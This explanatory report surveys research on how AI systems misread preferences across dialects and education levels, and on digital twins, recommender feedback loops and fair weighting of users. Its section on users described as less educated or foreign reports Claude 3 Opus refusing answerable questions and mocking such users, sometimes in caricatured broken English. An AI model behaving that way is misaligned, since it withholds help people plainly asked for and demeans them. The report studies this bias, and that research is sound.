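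The usual substitute is another person's judgment, and the standard for that judgment depends on the available evidence. For an infant, the law generally asks what would be in the child's best interests. For adults with disabilities, the United Nations committee on disability rights rejected that standard in 2014. It said that if real efforts to learn what a person wants have failed, others should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences. A relative might rely on what the person said earlier in life, or on how they react to music or company. This approach bases the decision on evidence about the individual, but it gives the interpreter a great deal of influence.

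Animals can provide evidence of their preferences through their behavior. Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of Fur-farmed Mink*, had mink push open weighted doors to reach different resources, and added weight to see how hard the animals would work for each. The mink valued a pool of water most among the extras. When the researchers blocked access to it, the animals' stress hormones rose about as much as when they went without food. A test like this measures the strength of a preference as well as its direction. But it covers only the options the experimenters provide, and an animal may work for something that harms it later.

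Future people leave no behavior to observe, so proposals for including them rely on representatives. In *Negotiating with the Future* (2017), Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues had small groups divide money, and their choices could leave less for later groups. When one member was assigned to speak for those later groups, 60% of groups chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% otherwise. Everyone in this experiment knew that the later groups would want more money, but a representative of people a century from now would have to guess what they will value. Adding more representatives from the present would not remove the errors they share.

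## How dialect, second languages and schooling affect what is read

Most people can say what they want, but an AI system has to interpret their words before it can learn anything from them. It tends to make the same mistakes with people who speak the same dialect, so these errors do not average out as a hesitant person's inconsistent choices do.

### Where language can distort a preference

Suppose Ana asks the cooking website's assistant aloud for "two lines, and no chemistry". If the speech recognition software drops the word "no" when it turns the recording into text, the learner records a request for chemistry.

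A system can also misread a correct transcript. In African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar, "my bread be sinking" means that the bread usually sinks. A system that thinks this refers to a single loaf will look for the wrong cause. If it then offers two answers that don't address the user's problem, the user's choice between them is weak evidence of what the user wanted.

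Reward models may also score the wording of an answer instead of its content. When a system has little data about someone, it may infer their preferences from patterns it has learned about people with the same dialect, country or level of schooling.

Any of these problems could make the system less accurate about a person's preferences, or could lead it to give that person worse answers. Most experiments measure only one of these effects. A wrong answer to a science question is bad service, but it doesn't show that the system misjudged what the user wanted, because nearly everyone who asks wants the correct answer.

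### Dialect in reward models

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models judge answers as well in African American Language (AAL) as in standard American English. They took the 1,843 non-programming examples from RewardBench, a public collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. They then used rule-based software to translate each prompt and both answers into AAL, first changing the grammar and then respelling some words to reflect pronunciation.

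Seventeen public reward models scored both versions. On average, they gave the better answer the higher score 78% of the time in standard English and 74% in AAL. Every model did worse in AAL, by between 1 and 7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly scored a refusal higher when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored an answer that supplied a PIN higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

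This is evidence of lower accuracy, since the models became worse at recovering known judgments. But those judgments did not come from AAL speakers. Some came from people who compared the standard English originals, and others from the assumption that a strong model's answer beats a weak model's. The test also translated both the prompts and the answers, whereas a chatbot would usually reply to an AAL speaker in standard English.

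Mire and colleagues also compared the scores for the two versions of each answer. All 17 models scored the standard English version higher, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03 (by convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large). But on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets, only six models scored standard English higher, while nine scored AAL higher and two showed no clear difference.

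One possible reason is the direction of translation. In the RewardBench pairs, software translated standard English originals into AAL. AAL-speaking linguistics students rated the naturalness of similar output from the software at only 3 out of 5. In the human-written pairs, the AAL text is the original and the standard English is the translation. The models may have partly favored originals over translations. The tweets also had no prompt, which is unusual for a reward model's input, so neither test settles how these models treat natural AAL in conversation.

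If a reward model penalizes AAL, the effect depends on which answers it compares. A penalty that applies equally to two AAL answers cancels out, like the extra points for physics abstracts in the previous section, so it cannot explain the four-point loss. The penalty matters when the answers are in different dialects. Suppose a user values a reply in AAL 0.3 units more than the same reply in standard English, and the reward model subtracts 0.5 units for AAL. The model then scores the standard English reply 0.2 units higher, and training makes the chatbot less likely to write in the dialect this user prefers.

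Mire and colleagues report that the reward models favored standard English replies, even to prompts in AAL. Whether this is a mistake depends on what AAL speakers want. Some might welcome a chatbot that writes as they do, and others might find it insulting. The researchers call for work with AAL speakers to find out.

### Dialect in reasoning tasks

Rule-based translation can miss much of how people talk. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 AAL speakers to rewrite 1,216 problems in programming, mathematics, logic and planning. The speakers checked one another's versions for naturalness, and other people checked that no necessary information was lost. Each problem has the same known answer in both dialects.

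The researchers ran the tests between September and December 2024. These are the results for four of the stronger models when they received the problem with no further instructions:

| Model | Solved in standard English | Solved in AAL | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 89.2% | 86.6% | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3% | 59.9% | 6.4 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | 11.6 |

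Most of GPT-4o's loss came from the planning problems, where its success rate fell from 78% to 31%. When the researchers told it to work step by step, its success rate fell only from 76% to 66%, so it could evidently understand much more of the AAL than its first results suggested. OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, had the smallest drop in the table, so newer reasoning models may have narrower gaps. All of these models are now several generations old, and the gap today could be quite different.

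Lin and colleagues also used rules to insert typical AAL features into the standard English problems. This lowered scores, but by less than the human rewriting did. Rule-based translations like those in *Rejected Dialects* may therefore miss some of what makes real AAL difficult for a model, though their awkwardness may create other difficulties.

These results show worse service for AAL speakers and bear only indirectly on preferences. A system that misunderstands AAL speakers more often will also collect more clicks from them on answers to questions they did not ask. A learner that treats those clicks as evidence of what they want would learn their preferences less accurately. Lin and colleagues did not test this.

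### Users described as less educated or foreign

A system may also answer the same question differently depending on what it knows about the person asking. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) put a short first-person biography before multiple-choice questions and varied the person's education, command of English and country of origin. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B on 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

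To isolate the effect of education, they wrote pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar language. On the science questions, the models answered correctly this often:

| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
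| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

GPT-4 stayed within a point of its usual score. Claude lost about 4 points for the less educated American and less than 1 for the educated Iranian, but 26 for the less educated Iranian. Llama did much worse with every biography, even the educated American's, so its losses reflect the presence of a biography more than the person's education.

A separate set of biographies, describing a less educated man and woman from each of the United States, Iran and China, gave a more uniform result. GPT-4's science score fell by 2 to 3 points for all six. Claude's fell by 3 to 4 points for the American users, 11 to 13 for the Chinese users and about 16 for the Iranian users. On TruthfulQA, all three models also did significantly worse when the biography presented the user as a non-native English speaker than when there was no biography.

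Refusals explain some of Claude's losses. It declined to answer 10.9% of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no biography. In some cases it said it could not answer confidently "based on the background you shared", although it answered the same question correctly for other users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of those to less educated users and under 1% of those to highly educated ones.

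Some of the mocking answers were in exaggerated broken English, which suggests the model may sometimes have treated the biography as a character to play rather than as a description of its user. The prompt did not say which it was. GPT-4 wrote many of the biographies, some in response to a request for someone "very uneducated" who "speaks poor English", which invites caricature. The researchers found no systematic difference between the GPT-4 biographies and those they adapted from real PhD students' biographies, although the real ones all described educated people.

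Few people introduce themselves this way to a chatbot. But many chatbots now remember personal details from earlier conversations, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite evidence that language models can infer a user's age, gender and education from their writing. A system may therefore get the same information without a biography.

The experiment measured quality of service on questions with fixed answers, but it still shows how a stereotype can replace a preference. When Claude withheld an answer from someone it took to be poorly educated, it acted on an assumption about what would be good for them, even though they had plainly asked for the answer.

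### Digital twins

The most direct evidence on preferences comes from *digital twins*, language models that use information about a particular person to answer questions as that person would. Like a value learner, a twin has to infer someone's views from what they have already said. Researchers can then ask the person and the twin the same new questions and compare their answers.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) did this in 19 studies, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. The studies have since appeared in *Science Advances*, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*. The 1,784 participants were Americans who had already spent about two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions on their background, personality, reasoning and economic choices. Between April and June 2025, they took part in new studies on subjects such as online privacy, hiring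 algorithms, misinformation and luxury goods. The researchers gave each person's earlier answers to GPT-4.1 and had it complete the same studies. This gave 164 outcomes for comparing people with their digital twins.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
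| More than 500 answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |

The accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses, which is why random answers do so well. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 83%. By this measure, hundreds of personal answers were hardly more useful than 14 demographic facts, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others also had twins who did. A correlation of 0.20 means that the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people. The personal answers did raise the correlation. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two demographically similar people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. A model that knows only their demographics might answer 3 for both, while their twins might answer 3 and 5. Both sets of answers are off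 by one point for each person, but only the twins' answers put the two people in the right order.

Much of the difficulty came from the questions, because what people had said earlier contained only limited information about how they would respond to these new situations. For comparison, the researchers trained a conventional statistical model to predict each outcome from the same personal data, using other participants' answers to the same question. Even when the model was trained on 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29.

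This also affects how to interpret the study's finding that twins varied less than real people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues treat this as a distortion, which it is for a researcher who wants to simulate a population. For a value learner, some of the reduced variation is appropriate shrinkage toward the average. A separate problem is that the twins shrank partly toward the model's own default answer, which can differ from the average person's. Across the outcomes, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation.

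### Who has the more accurate twin

Peng and colleagues calculated how accurate each participant's twin was across all outcomes, then modeled how that accuracy varied with the participant's demographics. Twins tended to be more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. The researchers plotted these differences but did not report their sizes as numbers.

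Some of the pattern could arise even if the model knew equally much about everyone. Answers that cluster near the middle will be closest to those of moderates. The 164 outcomes also include knowledge tests, on which the twins were nearly perfect. A twin that gets everything right will resemble a well-informed person more than a poorly informed one, but that doesn't mean it has misread the second person's preferences. Still, 123 of the outcomes did involve preferences, so knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Analyzing those 123 separately would help settle this.

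Stereotyping also contributed to the errors. The twins' answers were closer to those of a model given only the person's demographics than to the person's own. In a study on fees and surcharges, liberal participants supported government regulation more than conservatives did, but the liberals' twins exaggerated that support.

Peng and colleagues tried the same questions on three newer models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a DeepSeek model) and on a version of GPT-4.1 with extra training on the participants' earlier data. None significantly outperformed the original GPT-4.1. This comparison measured overall performance, not the gaps between groups.

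Twins have done better on other questions. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) used open models, including Qwen 3 and Gemma 4, to build twins of 500 participants in a long-running German household survey. The best combinations reached 78.8% accuracy and a correlation of 0.59 on survey questions whose answers the models had not seen. A person's answers to part of a household survey are probably better at predicting their other answers in it than their responses in an unfamiliar experiment. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro brought no improvement on Peng and colleagues' questions, so the choice of questions probably explains more of the difference than the choice of model.

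### The size of the gaps with a newer model

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides figures for the group gaps. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their opinions on social issues. The participants also completed surveys, then repeated them two weeks later. The repeat measured how consistent their answers were, which no earlier study of group gaps in this section did.

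The main test used questions on politics, religion, family and similar subjects from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. A simulation had to pick exactly the answer the person gave, with no credit for near misses. The gaps below are the difference, in percentage points, between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy:

| | Simulation from demographics | Simulation from interview and surveys | Person's own answers two weeks apart |
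|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Gap by education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Gap by income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Gap by political ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The demographic simulation was barely more accurate than always choosing the most common answer, which would have been right 59.3% of the time. Adding detailed information made the simulation more accurate and narrowed all three gaps. The remaining gaps were no larger than the differences in how consistently people answered. If members of one group change their answers more often, even a perfect model of their settled opinions would match their answers less often. Some of what looks like bias against a group could therefore come from inconsistent answers.

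This interpretation is tentative because the gap measures only the difference between the best and worst groups, and the group that was hardest to simulate may not be the one that changed its answers most. Gaps by gender were close to zero throughout. The gap by religious attendance grew instead, from 2.7 points with demographics alone to 3.9 with the interview and surveys.

Park and colleagues also tested how much the simulation depended on the way people talked. Using the interviews alone, it was right 69.4% of the time. Accuracy fell only to 68.7% when a language model reduced each interview to bullet points, which kept the facts but removed the speaker's style. It fell to 67.1% when the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript. This suggests that eloquence matters little, and length only slightly more, if people give the relevant facts. But a random fifth of a two-hour interview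 still covers many subjects, while a person who finds it hard to open up may leave the same subjects out every time. All the interviews were in English, so the result may not hold for people who would have to speak in a second language.

The interviews helped the model predict what participants would say about themselves, but not how they would behave in economic games played for real money, in which they could share, trust or cooperate. The simulations' average error in these games was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the model was given only demographics, and 0.29 when it was given the interview and surveys.

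Richer information reduced stereotyping. Simulations based on demographics agreed with the actual person on 61% of questions, and with a generic simulation, given no information about the person, on 75%. Simulations based on the interview and surveys agreed with the person on 73% and with the generic simulation on 64%. So when people supply only a few facts about themselves, the model is more likely to simulate its general idea of someone like them.

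Asking the public whether simulated answers look realistic may not reveal the problem. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), participants sometimes accepted familiar stereotypes and questioned only unfamiliar ones. The paper gives the example of a city that simulates its residents before planning a service. If the simulation shows all conservative residents preferring paper forms, planners might do less to reach them online, and those who would rather apply online would lose out because of a preference they never expressed.

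## How feedback loops in recommender systems widen the gap

If the city with the simulated residents offers conservatives only paper forms, its records will later show conservatives using paper. Those records will appear to confirm the simulation's mistake when a planner uses them to update it. Recommender systems, which pick films, songs or products for each user, have learned preferences from behavior for decades. Researchers have studied which users these systems serve badly and how such errors build up.

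### Learning one person's taste from other people

Most recommenders use *collaborative filtering*, which assumes that people who agreed in the past will keep agreeing. In the simplest version, the system predicts how Ana would rate a film by finding perhaps 50 users whose past ratings most resemble hers and averaging their ratings of it. It needs no information about the film itself.

Suppose Ana likes popular thrillers and Carla likes silent comedies and wrestling documentaries. Ana has hundreds of close matches. Carla has few, but the system still looks for 50 neighbors, so it includes people who share only a few well-known films with her, and its predictions for her shift toward their tastes. Researchers call users like Carla "grey sheep". *Leave No User Behind* (Li, Urbano and Hanjalic, 2021) uses the term *mainstream bias* for the resulting tendency to serve people with common tastes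 better.

A second version, *matrix factorization*, describes every user and every film with a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. All users share the same few dimensions, and training favors the ones that reduce total error most. A dimension that distinguishes silent comedies from other comedies reduces total error only slightly, because it helps very few people. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) considers an extreme case in which a majority and a minority like entirely different items and the learner keeps only the strongest patterns. It proves that the learner can then recommend each majority user's favorite item while giving minority users popular items they don't like.

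### Unusual tastes in films and music

Abdollahpouri, Burke and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, studied MovieLens 1M, a public collection of about a million ratings of 3,900 films by 6,040 people. They counted a film as popular if it was among the 20% with the most ratings. They defined niche users as the fifth of users with the smallest share of popular films among those they had rated, and compared them with everyone else. More than half the films that niche users had rated were unpopular.

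Every personalized algorithm in the study had *popularity bias*, meaning that it recommended popular films more often than users' histories justified. The mismatch was largest for users with niche tastes. *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues, 2021), a later study of the same data, found that one common algorithm took all its recommendations from the 111 most-rated films, even for users with the most unusual tastes.

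Niche users had rated more films than anyone else, so the recommender did not lack data about them. Rating so many films may partly explain why they looked niche, because a person who rates hundreds of films eventually runs out of popular ones. The measure also compares only how popular the films were, and a fan of obscure films might still enjoy a recommended hit.

Kowald, Schedl and Lex (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation*, repeated the analysis with 3,000 users of the music site Last.fm and also measured how accurately each algorithm predicted their listening. The figures are average errors on a scale from 0 to 1,000:

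| Method | Least mainstream 1,000 | Middle 1,000 | Most mainstream 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages for user and artist | 43.0 | 33.9 | 40.7 |
| Similar users | 49.8 | 42.5 | 46.0 |
| Similar users, adjusted for averages | 46.6 | 37.6 | 43.3 |
| Matrix factorization | 38.5 | 30.6 | 37.3 |

The least mainstream listeners had the largest errors with every method, but errors for the most mainstream were only 3–8% smaller. The middle group had much smaller errors than both. Kowald and colleagues think this is because its members had listened to about 715 artists each, compared with about 500 in the other groups. If so, listeners benefited more from providing more data than from having common tastes. The difference in popularity bias between groups, which was clear for films, mostly disappeared for music.

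Popularity bias may also be absent from commercial services. *Exploring Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation Models and Commercial Steaming Services* (2022) used simulated listeners to test Spotify, Amazon Music and YouTube Music, and found no evidence that any of them pushed a particular group toward more popular music than it had chosen. The test did not measure whether listeners would have liked the recommendations.

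Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, treat the problem as a mismatch between recommendations and each user's tastes. They point out that one person may like both huge hits and very obscure songs, which an average popularity score would hide. Their method estimates how far each user's recommendations are from that user's own mix of popular and obscure songs, then adjusts the model's internal calculations by a different amount for each person. It brought recommendations closer to users' histories without making them less accurate.

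Written language can partly make up for a lack of users with similar tastes. Li and colleagues built a recommender that had to retain enough information about each user to reconstruct their reviews. This requirement significantly improved predictions for people with unusual tastes and largely maintained them for everyone else. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) tested a system that generates explanations of why a customer might like a place and uses them in its predictions. It also helped most with people whose ratings were far from the average. Being articulate may therefore matter most for people whose tastes are poorly represented in the data.

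### Users who rate inconsistently

In *The Relationship between the Consistency of Users' Ratings and Recommendation Calibration* (2019), Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues appear to show that recommenders serve people with inconsistent ratings worse. They grouped MovieLens users by inconsistency and compared the genres recommended to each user with the genres that user had rated. A user whose history is 70% action films, for example, should get about 70% action films. The more inconsistent groups had worse matches under all four algorithms, with correlations from 0.53 to 0.96.

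However, the study defines inconsistency as the average distance between a user's ratings and everyone else's ratings of the same films. A person who gives a widely disliked film five stars every time they see it would count as inconsistent. The result is therefore about dissent, which quality filters for annotators also tend to misclassify as unreliability. The study also correlates averages for groups of users, which usually makes a relationship look stronger than it is among individuals.

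A follow-up paper, *Investigating Potential Factors Associated with Gender Discrimination in Collaborative Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Dehpanah and colleagues, 2020), found that the link between dissent and mismatched genres held only for men. Women received less accurate recommendations than men who dissented just as much. With the similar-users method, 23.5% of the films recommended to men were ones they had rated in data hidden from the algorithm, compared with 16.2% for women. Women had rated fewer films on average, which lowers this score because there are fewer hidden films to find. But with some algorithms, the gap remained between men and women who had rated the same number of films.

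Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, come closer to measuring consistency in the sense of β. They asked 306 users of a German film site to re-rate films, which gave 6,299 pairs of ratings. The differences within these pairs determine the *magic barrier*, the error that even a perfect recommender could not avoid. If someone gives the same film 3 stars in April and 4 in May, no single prediction can match both.

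Few sites collect repeat ratings, so Said and Bellogín instead measured each user's coherence, meaning how little their ratings varied within a genre. More coherent users also tended to give more similar ratings when they rated the same item again (the correlation between coherence and noise in repeat ratings was about −0.4). On MovieLens, prediction errors for the least coherent tenth of users were 26–32% above the overall figure. On the review site Yelp, errors were 9% higher for the least coherent tenth, and almost the same for the more and less coherent halves.

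Some of that extra error is the magic barrier. Ratings are also harder to predict for people who use the whole scale than for people who give nearly everything four stars, even if both groups are perfectly consistent. The study supports the claim that inconsistent people's ratings are harder to predict, but it is weaker evidence that these people like their recommendations less.

Unusual combinations of tastes may be a bigger obstacle than unusual tastes. *Quantifying User Coherence* (Soumm, Fournier Montgieux et al., 2024; presented at a conference in 2026) tested seven algorithms on nine datasets. It scored each user on how rare their items were and on how rarely other people combined those items. Someone who watches only one unknown director's films has rare but coherent tastes, while someone who watches *Frozen*, *Joker* and *Avatar* has common but incoherent ones. All the algorithms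 did badly for incoherent users, and the more complex algorithms improved results mainly for coherent ones. A person who has loved both horror and Bollywood for twenty years may find no other users who share the whole pattern, while the unknown director's fan has a few.

### When recommendations become data

People can only rate what they come across, which a recommender influences. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues simulated this process on MovieLens for 20 rounds in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020). In each round, an algorithm recommended films, simulated users picked some of them, and the researchers added those picks to the users' histories and retrained the algorithm.

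Recommendations became steadily more concentrated on popular films. The women's recorded tastes moved toward the overall pattern, which was mostly the men's because men had supplied about three quarters of the original ratings. The women's records also moved further from their starting point than the men's did. The women had not changed, but the system had replaced evidence of their tastes with records of its own recommendations.

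The simulation probably exaggerates the effect, because its users chose films by their position in the list rather than by their own tastes. Real users can ignore a bad recommendation, though they still cannot choose films they never see.

### When badly served people leave

A stronger loop begins when people stop using a system that serves them badly. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe it with one equation for each group of users:

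next size = current size × share retained + newcomers

As the system makes more errors for a group, a smaller share of that group keeps using it. In each round, the developer retrains the system to minimize the average error over the remaining users.

In their example, a system has to choose one number for everybody. Half the users want −1 and half want 1, which could stand for very short and very long answers. A user's error is the squared distance between the system's number and the one they want, and the share of users who stay is exp(−error). When the two groups are the same size, choosing 0 gives the lowest average error. Everyone then has an error of 1, and 37% of each group stays. If both groups attract the same number of newcomers, they remain equal in size.

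This balance is unstable. Suppose the group that wants 1 gets ahead by a small fraction m of all users:

1. The average of what users want, and therefore the system's number, moves from 0 to m.
2. The larger group's error falls to about 1 − 2m, and the smaller group's rises to about 1 + 2m.
3. The share retained becomes about 0.37 × (1 + 2m) in the larger group and 0.37 × (1 − 2m) in the smaller one.
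4. The lead in the next round is therefore about 0.37 × 3 = 1.10 times the current lead. The newcomers cancel out because both groups gain the same number.

Any lead, however small, grows by about 10% a round at first. Hashimoto and colleagues reach the same conclusion by comparing two quantities. The first is how strongly the groups' errors respond to a change in the mix of users, which is 4. The second is the largest response at which retention can still keep the groups in balance, which is 2(e − 1), or about 3.4. Since 4 is larger, the groups move apart.

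Running the equation forward from a split of 55 to 45 gives:

| Round | Smaller group's share of users | Smaller group's error | Smaller group retained | Larger group retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 1.21 | 30% | 44% |
| 10 | 37% | 1.57 | 21% | 57% |
| 20 | 23% | 2.35 | 10% | 80% |
| 30 | 12% | 3.12 | 4% | 95% |

The smaller group never disappears, because newcomers keep arriving. After 30 rounds, it still has about three quarters of its original size, but almost all of its members leave after one round. Its share falls mainly because the larger group has grown more than fourfold. In the long run, the system's number approaches 1 and the smaller group's error approaches 4.

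If the system minimizes absolute error instead of squared error, its best choice is the median of the numbers users want. One extra user in either group then moves the median all the way to what that group wants, and no pattern of retention can preserve the balance.

Hashimoto and colleagues assume a fixed number of newcomers for each group, but people may also join a service because others like them already use it. In a simulation from *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023), each newcomer's chance of belonging to a group equaled that group's current share of users. One group started with 504 of 1,000 users, or 50.4%, and ended with 8.9%.

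### Training for the worst mix of users

Developers could protect small groups by tracking each group's errors, but they often don't know who belongs to which group. Hashimoto and colleagues propose *distributionally robust optimization*, which doesn't require this information. The developer guesses how small the smallest group might be, then trains the system to do well under the worst reweighting of users that would allow for a group of that size. In practice, the method gives no weight to users whose error is below a threshold and the most weight to those furthest above it.

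Suppose 90% of users want −1, 10% want 1, and the error for each user is the distance between what they want and the system's output. Ordinary training produces −1, which gives the majority an error of 0 and the minority an error of 2. The robust method produces a number close to 0, which gives everyone an error of about 1. This halves the minority's error but raises the average error from 0.2 to about 1.

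The method also gives more weight to anyone whose judgments the system cannot predict, including people who answer at random or want to sabotage it. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with the usual statistical practice of discounting outliers. The Dawid-Skene method instead treats such judgments as evidence that an annotator is unreliable.

The researchers tested the remedy on software that suggests the next word as a person types. They trained simple language models on five mixes of tweets in African American Language and standard American English, using both training methods. They paid people on Mechanical Turk to retype ten tweets in one of the dialects with suggestions from one of these models. Each of the 1,000 responses included a satisfaction score from 1 to 5 and an answer about whether the person would use the suggestions in their own writing.

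The researchers used these answers to simulate how the two groups would grow or shrink. In the simulation, robust training raised the African American Language group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 70% to 85%. The other group did slightly worse, but its losses were much smaller than in the invented example, perhaps because the two dialects share most of their words.

This is limited evidence about whether users actually leave. The workers typed tweets that the researchers assigned, so they may not have spoken the dialect themselves. Nobody left the service, and saying yes to a survey question takes less commitment than continuing to use a product.

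### What the loop requires

A gap grows in this way only if the developer retrains the system on data from its current users, badly served users leave or stop supplying data, and the groups share a model that cannot suit one group better without suiting another worse. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) prove a general version of this in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*. If a group is always treated better and retains more of its users as its share grows, while the other group is treated worse and retains fewer, then once a group's share starts to fall, it will keep falling.

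They also show that a fairness rule stops this only if it equalizes whatever makes people leave. A lender could reject equally many applicants from two groups, for example, but one group will still shrink if people leave because the lender treats the groups differently in some other way.

Chatbots trained on user feedback meet these conditions in part. If a developer trains on thumbs-up clicks, badly served users drop out of the data as soon as they stop clicking, even if they keep using the chatbot. A standard reward model also gives each response one score for all users. But hired annotators keep working as long as a company pays them, even if they would never use the chatbot. Written principles and AI judges don't depend on who uses the chatbot either. These sources weaken the loop, although they can keep an existing bias in place.

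The case for the retention loop rests on proofs, simulations and survey answers. Hashimoto et al. and Zhang et al. show how a gap could grow, but they did not follow users of a deployed chatbot to see whether a gap grew.

The loop also weakens if errors have less effect on whether people stay. In the example with −1 and 1, suppose 37% of each group still stayed at an error of 1, but a change in error affected retention half as much. A small lead would then shrink by about a quarter each round, and the groups would return to balance.

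Partial personalization limits the harm but may not stop the drift. Suppose the system gives each user a number halfway between the shared one and the one that user wants. More people in both groups stay, and a small lead still grows by about 17% a round. But the smaller group's error cannot exceed 1, whereas it approaches 4 without personalization. Full personalization would remove the conflict if the system could learn each person's preferences accurately without relying on data from similar users.

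The loop also slows when users have no alternative. An employee required to use the company's chatbot will keep using it, and may keep supplying data, however badly it works for them. Their group does not shrink, but they still get bad answers.

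## When unequal influence is unfair

A film recommender may serve a fan with unusual tastes badly without anyone wronging them. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is aligned without asking for whom. A system can perform almost perfectly and still pursue one group's goals at another's expense. Whether that is unfair depends on what the system or the people running it owe everyone else.

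### Equal concern

Utilitarians judge a decision by its effects on the welfare of everyone involved, and count each person's welfare equally. The economist John Harsanyi gave a formal argument for this view in 1955. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues state his result as

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

where U is the value of an outcome to society, each Uᵢ is its value to one person, and each wᵢ is a fixed weight. The theorem assumes that individual and social judgments both follow the standard axioms for rational choice under risk. It also assumes that if a prospect is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, it is better overall. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* calls this second assumption an expression of ethical individualism, because it leaves no room for separate interests of a state or a culture.

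The theorem does not require the weights to be equal. To justify equal weights, Harsanyi imagined an observer with an equal chance of ending up in anyone's place (Heath, 1988). An observer who is neutral about risk would choose the arrangement with the highest average welfare, which means giving everyone the same weight.

These weights apply to people's welfare. How far to trust a person's clicks is a separate question about evidence. On this view, a learner that discounts a noisy signal does not give that person's welfare less weight, just as a nurse who doubts a reading from a faulty thermometer does not care less about the patient.

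In the earlier model of 100 people, weighting by reliability gave the two halves expected benefits of 0.041τ and 0.021τ, an average of 0.031τ. Equal weights would give everyone an expected benefit of 0.029τ. Harsanyi's observer would choose the unequal weights because their average is about 6% higher.

Judging actions only by the welfare of the worst-off person reverses this choice. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, mention this rule as a version of John Rawls's theory that is common in economics. Under this rule, equal weights are better because they give the worst-off 0.029τ instead of 0.021τ. Caring about everyone's welfare therefore doesn't justify weighting by reliability unless we also judge actions by total welfare.

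Equal concern can protect people who have no influence. In *Practical Ethics*, Singer imagines the residents of a fallout shelter voting on whether to admit people trapped outside after a nuclear war. The outsiders have no vote, and many residents who don't want to give up tennis and swimming support a few articulate opponents of letting them in. Singer uses the story to introduce the treatment of real refugees, and argues that equal consideration of interests puts the more pressing interests first. In *All Animals are Equal*, Singer writes that equal consideration may lead to different treatment. A learner could follow this principle by giving extra attention to a hard-to-read person with a lot at stake.

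Sen and Williams object that utilitarianism treats people as places where utility happens to be located, much as a study of national petrol consumption treats individual petrol tanks. Once the learner has added up everyone's utility, it no longer matters who got what. Sen and Williams suggest that giving someone a fair deal may be important even if that person doesn't specifically want one.

### Equal say

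Defenders of an equal say think it is mostly luck whether a person's preferences are easy to read. In their view, nobody deserves more influence for having grown up speaking the language of the training data or for having time to write a long review.

The political theorist Lynn Sanders made a related argument about democratic debate in "Against Deliberation" (1997). In passages quoted by Levine, who teaches civic studies, Sanders says that some citizens are better than others at making their arguments sound reasonable, and so already seem to be behaving democratically. She doubts that education or better rules would be enough, because listeners may ignore some people however good their reasons are. Levine takes these concerns seriously but points out that powerful people often refuse to give reasons at all, and that people without power have long demanded them.

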